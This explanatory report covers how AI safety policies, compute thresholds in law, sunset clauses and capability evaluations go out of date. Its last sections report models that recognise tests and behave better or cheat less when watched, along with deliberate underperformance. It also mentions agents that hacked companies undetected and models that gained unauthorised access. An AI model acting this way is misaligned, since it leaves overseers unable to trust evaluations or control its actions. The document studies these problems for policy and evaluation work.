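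Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, extended the calendar interval to six months and kept the fourfold limit on effective compute, but dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% allowance. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Testers would instead try to match the effort of a realistic attacker and informally forecast how much results might improve before the next round.

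The revision also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and strengthen its protections. Anthropic would also re-approve its ASL-3 protections at least once a year. These rules fail closed, unlike the original tests, which a model could pass merely by not triggering a warning.

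The six-month interval would not have fitted within the old buffer of a factor of six. At Anthropic's estimate of a factor of 3 a year, later improvements contribute a factor of about 1.7 over six months. Multiplied by the factor of almost 4 from training, this gives 6.9, compared with 5.3 under the three-month rule. The total stays below six only if later improvements contribute less than a factor of 2.25 a year. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's estimate was too high, and at a factor of 2 a year the six-month interval would just fit. Anthropic justified the change by saying that a three-month schedule made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones, not by citing evidence that progress was slower than it had thought.

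### Fixed deadlines or better tests

With a fixed deadline, people can tell whether a company has kept its promise. Because version 1.0 of its policy set a numerical deadline, Anthropic could report an overrun of exactly three days. Staff can also plan around a deadline, and a board can ask whether it was met without understanding the tests.

The argument for a longer interval is that a poor test can do more harm than a late one. Anthropic estimates that three more months of improvements are equivalent to about a 1.3-fold increase in effective compute. If testers use that time to uncover abilities that a rushed test would have missed, and these are equivalent to a twofold increase, they understand the model better despite the delay. Anthropic's review supports this argument because some of the company's tests had left out standard techniques. But the review does not show that the three-month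 deadline caused those omissions, or that six months would prevent them.

Stein-Perlman accepted a six-month testing interval for the time being, but he objected to the wording of version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. Under that version, Anthropic would "routinely" carry out a preliminary check, a term the policy did not define. A full assessment would follow only if the check found a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. He wanted a plain promise of a full assessment at least every six months.

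A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the revision, replied that the policy already promised this. Stein-Perlman answered that if "routinely" meant every two months, Anthropic could check a model after five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not check again until seven and a half months. The policy allowed about a month to complete an assessment, so the result might not arrive until eight and a half months.

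He agreed that Anthropic surely intended a maximum of six months, but he was mainly concerned that unclear wording makes it harder to state what a company has promised and to compare that with other companies' promises. Another commenter defended a different part of the change. Version 1.0 had implied a deadline for finishing the tests, which is awkward when nobody knows how long they will take, whereas version 2.0 was meant to set when they start. That is a reasonable way to avoid rushed work, but it requires a firm start date, which the word "routinely" doesn't provide.

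They also disagreed about the quality of the tests. Anthropic had said there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models' capabilities, but Stein-Perlman did not believe this. The Anthropic employee conceded that the tests had significantly understated what the models could do, but argued that the models were so far below the thresholds that better tests were unlikely to have changed the outcome. Stein-Perlman agreed with that conclusion. The argument weakens with each new model, because more capable models are closer to the thresholds.

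For this reason, he thought a six-month interval would become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. He would then want companies to test the final version of each model before release, though he recognised that such tests delay the release and so give companies a reason to rush the testing.

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, would be met if effective compute grew, or looked set to grow, by a factor of about 1,000 in a year instead of 35. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of about 32 between two tests six months apart. Stein-Perlman pointed out that if a company waits to observe such a year, progress will already be faster than that by the end of it.

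Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. If effective compute grew 1,000-fold in a year, it would double about every five weeks, only slightly longer than the month or so that version 2.0 allowed for a single round of tests. Anthropic kept version 2 with minor revisions until February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy.

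## 2023 to 2026: compute thresholds, review dates and sunset clauses in law

Anthropic could change its testing interval by issuing a new version of its own policy. Changing a number in a law is slower because it usually takes a new bill or a formal rule, and the old number stays in force until then. Since 2023, the US government, the European Union and California have each written a training compute threshold into their AI rules. Each threshold reflects the models that existed when officials chose it. Some laws also expire on a fixed date, whether or not the problem they address has gone away.

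### How a law fixes a moment in technology

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Lawmakers use it in place of a direct measure of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of California's AI safety bill, explains that they do so because progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources for training, so the most advanced models at any time are generally the ones trained with the most computation. The threshold works as long as that remains true and the number stays close to the amount of computation used to train the most advanced models.

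President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any model was publicly known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold.

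The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold: it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The model's developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the public across the EU.

California again set a threshold of 10^26 operations in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the definition reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer above the threshold must publish a short report on each model. If it also earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow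 a full safety framework.

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fivefold each year. At that rate, the largest models take about 17 months to go from the threshold of 10^25 operations to the tenfold higher threshold of 10^26.

### Ordinary models rise above the threshold

As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train models that exceed a fixed compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take roughly 100 times as much computation to train as models did in 2023. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. A model trained with 100 times as much computation would have taken 2 × 10^27. A developer using just 0.5% of that amount would reach the EU threshold and come under rules meant for the most powerful models.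 California's threshold is 5% of that amount.

The number of models above each threshold shows the same difference. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on SB 53, counted only three models above California's threshold, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that observers expected "tens of models" to pass the EU threshold within months.

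The law firm Orrick calls this "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It wastes money and attention more than it reduces safety, because a company with an unremarkable model has to carry out assessments designed for the frontier, and the regulator has to read them. California's revenue condition limits the problem, since a small company that crosses 10^26 has only the lighter duties. Legislators raised that condition from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill.

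### Capable models stay below it

A fixed threshold can also exclude models that raise safety concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, noted that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions, and to hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an agent.

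The gap is easy to estimate. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the base for its 2025 models, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the EU threshold and about one-thirtieth of the threshold in California's SB 53, which counts further training toward the total. The test results show that training compute is a poor indicator of how well a developer has protected a model. They do not prove that DeepSeek's models could cause a catastrophe, because they concern weak safeguards rather than dangerous abilities.

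Better algorithms let developers train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. A model trained with 10^27 operations uses ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, another developer could match that model with 10^26 operations after about 25 months, and would then have no obligations under the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of efficiency gains that would put the delay between 15 and 40 months.

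Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can shorten the delay further. SB 53's definition counts the computation a developer applies to its own model and to the model it started from, but does not mention computation someone else used to train the stronger model. A developer could therefore use 10^25 operations to train a model on the outputs of one that took 10^27, and apparently count only the smaller figure.

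Neither threshold includes the computation used when a model is run, although this computation made a substantial difference in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. A law based only on training computation would assign an agent the same level of risk whatever its token budget.

An outdated compute threshold can therefore impose duties meant for frontier models on an ordinary model, while exempting a more capable one that was trained more efficiently.

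### Who can change the number

Legislators knew that these figures would age, and they provided for changes in different ways.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 | Commerce Department | The president revoked the order in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and a training cost of $100 million | A state agency, by regulation | The governor vetoed the bill |
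| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | European Commission, by delegated act | No commitment to an update by April 2026 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | State legislature, on yearly advice | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |

The European Commission has the most direct power to change the threshold. It can do so by a delegated act, a rule that it makes itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with changes such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but leaves it to judge when an amendment is necessary.

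The Commission can also assess models individually. The developer of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent. These provisions could compensate for a threshold that is too low or too high.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. Those criteria matter most for capable models that fall below the threshold. By April, according to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

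The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

The Act's general review dates do little to keep the compute threshold up to date. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a yearly review of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, but not of the threshold. The first report on the whole law is due in August 2029. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it increases 3,125-fold in five years.

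An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns. The Department of Technology now sends the legislature recommendations each year, and only a new law can change the definition.

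SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to set a new threshold by 2027. If the agency missed the deadline, the existing definition would have stayed in force until it acted, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This rule was useful because a delay would not have left developers without a threshold.

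### California after its first year

California's Department of Technology stopped taking public comments on SB 53's definitions on 1 June 2026. The first report is not due until 1 January 2027, and by August the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

Even after a prompt recommendation, a new threshold would probably not apply until January 2028 unless legislators treated it as urgent, because California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training runs would by then be almost 40 times the size they were when Newsom signed SB 53.

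The Carnegie Endowment returned to the law in November 2026 with *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement it. The title refers to an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check what the companies report. *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among several early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It treats SB 53 as a first step and notes that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

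Over the same year, risks that had been hypothetical were documented. *Trust but Verify* mentions models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These events showed that another part of SB 53 had become outdated faster than the compute threshold.

In 2025, California legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. Loss of control over a model counted only if it caused death or injury. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Governor of California described AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and asked officials to consider a definition covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The 2025 wording could easily miss such a case, because an agent can spend months inside another company's network without physically hurting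 anyone. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

Legislators had also deleted a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Setting that date meant assuming that developers could do without outside audits until then. In his September 2026 order, Newsom asked for advice on placing independent auditors inside the laboratories, more than three years before the deleted requirement would have taken effect.

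The order did not call for advice on the compute threshold. Newsom announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include state safety standards for all AI companies, continuing outside tests and power to order an emergency shutdown. These are still proposals, but if the legislature applied baseline standards to every developer, the 10^26 figure would matter less, because companies below it would also have some duties.

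### What lapses when a law expires

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. If a law requiring companies to test their models expires, they no longer have to test, so the law fails open. An exemption from a testing rule fails closed, because the rule applies to the exempted companies again once the exemption expires.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is harder to classify. It encourages companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks by protecting those who do so. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists what companies lost when the Act expired on 30 September 2025:

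- protection from liability for sharing the information
- protection under antitrust law, which might otherwise discourage competitors from cooperating
- exemption from public disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act
- limits on regulators' use of the information they shared

These are formally exemptions, and their expiry restored the ordinary legal rules, so in legal terms the Act arguably failed closed. For the country's computer networks it failed open, because the activity it permitted was a security measure, and attackers gain when companies become more cautious about sharing warnings. Legislators who attach an end date to an exemption need to ask whether people use it to take risks or to reduce them.

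Companies could still share information after the Act expired, but with less legal certainty. Mayer Brown warned that this might discourage them from doing so. Congress then restored the Act, let it lapse again and restored it once more.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force under its original end date |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks |
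| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the bill that ended a government shutdown |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a spending law |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law |

The February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to the law-firm note *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. That helped companies that had kept sharing during the gap, but it came too late for the warnings that more cautious companies had withheld. In October 2025, nobody could be sure that Congress would backdate the protection.

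This happened to a law that has long had support from both parties, industry and successive presidents, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). The dispute is over what else a renewal should contain. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. An end date gives bargaining power to anyone who can block a renewal, including people who care mainly about another issue.

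Congress has mostly responded to the sunset clause in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act by setting new deadlines, although supporters of such clauses argue that they make legislators re-examine old laws. The February renewal changed only the date, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. In November, business groups asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The current extension expires on 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

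### A ten-year limit on state AI laws

In 2025, Congress considered a proposal that would have banned or discouraged state AI laws for ten years. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, a law-firm note from that period, described the proposal as putting Congress on course for conflict with states such as California and New York. The House passed a version in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

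The ban would have worked as an exemption for AI developers, and an exemption fails closed only if a rule is ready to apply when it ends. States would have regained their powers in 2035, but no protections would have taken effect automatically, because legislators would still have had to write and pass laws that the ban had discouraged them from preparing.

Ten years is also a very long time for this technology. Even if training computation only doubled each year, it would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Supporters wanted to spare companies from following fifty different sets of rules, which was a reasonable aim but did not in itself require the ban to last ten years. A ban that ended after two years, or once Congress passed a national law, would have relied much less on a forecast.

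### Fixed numbers or adjustable criteria

Despite their short lives, compute thresholds remain popular. ARI, an advocacy group, still uses 10^26 in its blueprint for a federal law, which is meant to cover only a handful of well-resourced developers. A developer can estimate its computation from the number of chips it plans to use and the length of the training run, so it can tell before training whether the law will apply. Outsiders can make a rough check, as with DeepSeek-V3. Small companies don't need to hire a lawyer or pay for dangerous-capability tests to see that they are far below the threshold.

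For California's review, SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that others can verify. A test of ability is hard to apply early because there must first be a model to test. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It may well recommend another numerical threshold.

Some legislators have proposed spending thresholds instead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. As computing gets cheaper, the same money buys more operations, so a spending threshold excludes many ordinary models that a compute threshold would gradually come to cover. For the same reason, it is worse at covering capable models trained cheaply.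 SB 1047 required both a large amount of computation and a high cost, so it would have shared this weakness.

Criteria based on a model's abilities track risk more closely than compute thresholds do, but they take more work to apply, and companies may dispute the result. Bertuzzi presents the EU's delay as a conflict between adapting to the market and keeping the law predictable. If officials can change the criteria at any time, a company might start a training run under one set of duties and finish it under another. Governments may also choose different criteria. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that frontier AI rules already impose many of the same duties but differ in which models they cover.

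AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with transparency because detailed rules can't keep up with AI. A duty to publish and follow a safety framework goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests, since the company can update the tests itself. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. But a transparency law still has to define which developers it covers, and SB 53 does that with the 10^26 figure.

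The EU's combination of a compute threshold and case-by-case decisions seems the most promising in theory. The threshold provides a simple first check, and officials can then exempt a harmless model above it or add a dangerous one below it. The second step requires clear criteria for judging models, and staff to look for capable ones among the many that developers don't have to report. The Commission postponed its work on those criteria in the year that enforcement began.

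## 2025 to 2026: evaluations that models outgrew

Criteria based on a model's abilities, like those the European Commission has postponed, depend on tests that distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. Between 2024 and 2026, models began to pass many of these tests. Companies had cited earlier models' low scores as evidence that those models were safe to release, and they lost that evidence as scores rose.

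### How saturation breaks the inability argument

The inability argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model could do the dangerous thing, it would pass the test.
2. The model does not pass the test.
3. Therefore, the model cannot do the dangerous thing.

In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, Lawrence Chan of METR explains that companies were implicitly relying on the argument that a model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone make a bioweapon.

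When a test saturates, the second premise becomes false and the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. Many people who could pass a biology quiz could not make a bioweapon, and the same may be true of a model. Unlike a low score, a high score doesn't put an upper limit on a model's ability. It only shows that the limit is somewhere above the test.

Easy tests saturate first, but they support the first premise best. A model that can design a weapon would almost certainly pass a basic quiz, so failing the quiz is strong evidence of inability. A harder test takes longer to saturate, but a model might fail it and still be dangerous, for instance because the test requires skills that an attacker would not need.

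Models outgrew some tests within months. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Anthropic and OpenAI have used to assess biological risk, appeared in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. Lab-Bench, a test of biology skills, appeared in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts achieved with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the publication Transformer that inability arguments would "fail over the next year".

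Anthropic had used its tests for automated AI research to show that earlier models were below its next threshold, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the tests' range in February 2026. Anthropic then asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote colleague, and they said it could not. The company acknowledged that ruling out the threshold had become harder and more subjective. Its researchers know the model and the job well, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders cannot repeat the survey.

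### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is a widely shared measure of AI progress, and its recent history shows how a test lost the ability to put an upper limit on what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

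METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the time a person needs, t:

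p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the formula match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives a probability of one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimates that the strongest public models of early 2026 succeeded half the time at tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time at tasks of about 1.5 hours. These estimates imply a β of about 0.67. With that β, a model would complete 39% of 24-hour tasks and 20% of 96-hour tasks. A time horizon of 12 hours is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task that takes an expert two weeks.

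Repeated attempts help a model with only some tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. An attacker with the budget for many attempts would benefit mainly on the tasks that the model sometimes solved.

### Why the upper limit disappeared

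METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. Short tasks that a model solves rule out a very small h, and long tasks that it fails rule out a very large one. If a model solved every task, a larger h would always fit the results better, so the calculation would have no finite answer.

METR tried to keep ahead of the models by adding tasks. At the end of January 2026, it released an enlarged set of 228, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR (2026) reported that this lowered the top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. About three weeks later, on 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. It initially estimated that model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of roughly 6 to 98 hours, so the top was almost seven times the central estimate.

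The longest tasks are the least well measured. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. An analysis by a researcher at METR found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. No task in the set takes longer than 30 hours, so the curve beyond that is extrapolation. Even if the 31 tasks were independent and their lengths were known exactly, a 50% success rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

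In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The METR researcher also tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results, and most lowered the figure further.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
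|---|---|
| As first published | 14.5 hours |
| After the March correction | 12.0 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | about 8.4 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |

Counting the few failures on very easy tasks as successes makes the curve steeper, which lowers the estimate because a steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Performance on tasks of a few minutes thus changes the estimate for tasks of a whole working day, since there is so little evidence from long tasks.

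All the figures in the table lie within the corrected interval. They make the central estimate look too high, but an inability argument depends on the upper end of the interval. A company cannot use an interval that extends to 66 hours to show that its model could not complete a 60-hour attack.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included, and the rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is good enough for forecasting progress, but a capability threshold is a fixed level, so a company needs to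 know where its model stands now, which the individual estimates measure less reliably.

The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore advance from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that uses the trend to calculate how long a safety margin will last would need to know which part of the scale its model is on.

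In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The notice states a lifetime assumption, which is useful because anyone who consults the chart can see where the measurements stop being reliable.

### Longer tasks and what they cost

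METR and the research group Epoch AI had already built MirrorCode, a set of harder tasks in which a model has to recreate an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believed would take a human engineer weeks. METR had hoped to use such tasks to extend its measurements, but according to one of its researchers, the new tasks were less representative than the existing ones, and models seem to have partly saturated them while the two organisations were still developing them.

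METR published a further update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and says that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

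This is faster than Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January. Her central forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra had already reached 40 hours in November, though on a different set of tasks.

At that rate, a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would reach 160 hours in about seven months. Timing people on tasks that long is expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, which a METR researcher estimated could easily cost more than a million dollars. Fifty tasks of 128 hours would require 12,800 hours. Evaluators therefore have to quadruple the human work to gain about seven months, and they need some of that time to design the tasks and find people to attempt them.

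Models do less well on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because people have to judge the results.

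### Cyber tests

Public cyber tests lost their value even sooner. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By late 2025, his team considered the benchmarks "useless", according to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026). Older benchmarks mostly consist of narrow puzzles, such as scripted hacking challenges or searches for known bugs, which models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 now solve easily.

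The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks are closer to a real operation, but performance was still rising at the largest budget. A failed attack would therefore show only that the model could not succeed with that much money.

Evaluators like cyber and coding tasks because a program can check automatically whether the model succeeded. Developers can use the same kind of check to train models by reinforcement learning, and this training has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The tests that are easiest to score therefore tend to measure the abilities that developers can most easily improve, so these tests will probably saturate early.

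In July 2026, when Constantin described this problem, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for testing the strongest models. Secrecy can keep the answers out of training data, but it doesn't make the tasks harder. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a classified test had saturated.

### Tasks that leak into training data

A test can also expire because its tasks or solutions end up in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers it could not have worked out, which raises its score without improving its ability. For an inability argument, this error is fairly safe, because it makes the model appear more dangerous than it is. But people may get used to blaming leaks for high scores and dismiss one that reflects real ability.

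Opus 4.6 shows how difficult it is to tell the difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them changes most models' estimated time horizons by 5% to 10%, but reduces Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a group of five public tasks in AI research. In one of these tasks, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time and Opus 4.5 never did.

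When METR asked about this, Anthropic replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The researcher who analysed the results thought the high scores were probably genuine, because the RE-Bench tasks involve optimising code and Opus 4.6 does well at optimisation elsewhere. On this view, the 40% drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have ruled out a leak.

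Keeping tasks private delays leaks but makes testing more complicated. To test an openly available model on private tasks, METR has to find a hosting company that will not store the prompts. Evaluators could instead use unsolved problems, which have no solution to leak, but each problem works only until somebody publishes an answer.

Cheating can similarly raise scores. METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the recorded successes illegitimate, according to Metavert. Reviewers have to find these runs, which makes each evaluation take longer.

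### Models that recognise a test

The first premise of the inability argument assumes that a model capable of a dangerous task would pass the test for it. That assumption is false if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly. Recognising the test also affects evaluations of what a model chooses to do. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, its good results are little evidence of how it will behave in real use.

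METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, treats this as a present problem. It describes AI systems as typically aware that they are being tested and behaving better as a result. METR adds that capable models may also hold back on other kinds of evaluation.

In December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* reported that newer OpenAI models can often tell when they are being tested. A month earlier, OpenAI had published research on whether recognizing a test changes what models do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, both in safety tests and in similar situations from real use.

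All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, the opposite of what most people would fear. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct aim of the evaluation or an incorrect one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the aim. For example, a model that believes a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect when working for a real customer.

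A rough experiment on Anthropic's models points to the more worrying possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Some prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

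These results may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning an evaluation has little effect, because the added line also tells the model that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is a strong hint about its aim. The two findings would fit together if models respond mainly to what they think evaluators are looking for. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, which suggests that its low cheating rate on the staged tasks may not carry over to real work.

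This ability can arise between one version of a model and the next. Four days before the Fable 5.2 result, peralice had described the ability as something current models lacked. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A behavioural test that worked on last year's model may therefore measure something else in its successor, even if the test is unchanged.

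METR is considering several remedies, including more realistic simulations and probes that look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. It's unsure whether simulations can be made realistic enough. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This would show when a test stops predicting behaviour, but only for situations that also occur in real use.

### The case for keeping a saturated test

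A test that every new model passes can still serve as an alarm, like the self-replication tasks in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A company that strengthens its protections when a model passes doesn't need to know how far the model's abilities exceed the test. The same test may also still put an upper limit on the estimated abilities of smaller, cheaper models that fail it.

Such an alarm gives new information only once. Every later model will also set it off, and the test cannot distinguish a model slightly above the alarm level from one far beyond it. A company with several levels of protection needs a working test for each. It may also decide from other evidence, as Anthropic did with its survey of researchers, that a model is still below the threshold, in which case the decision no longer rests on the test.

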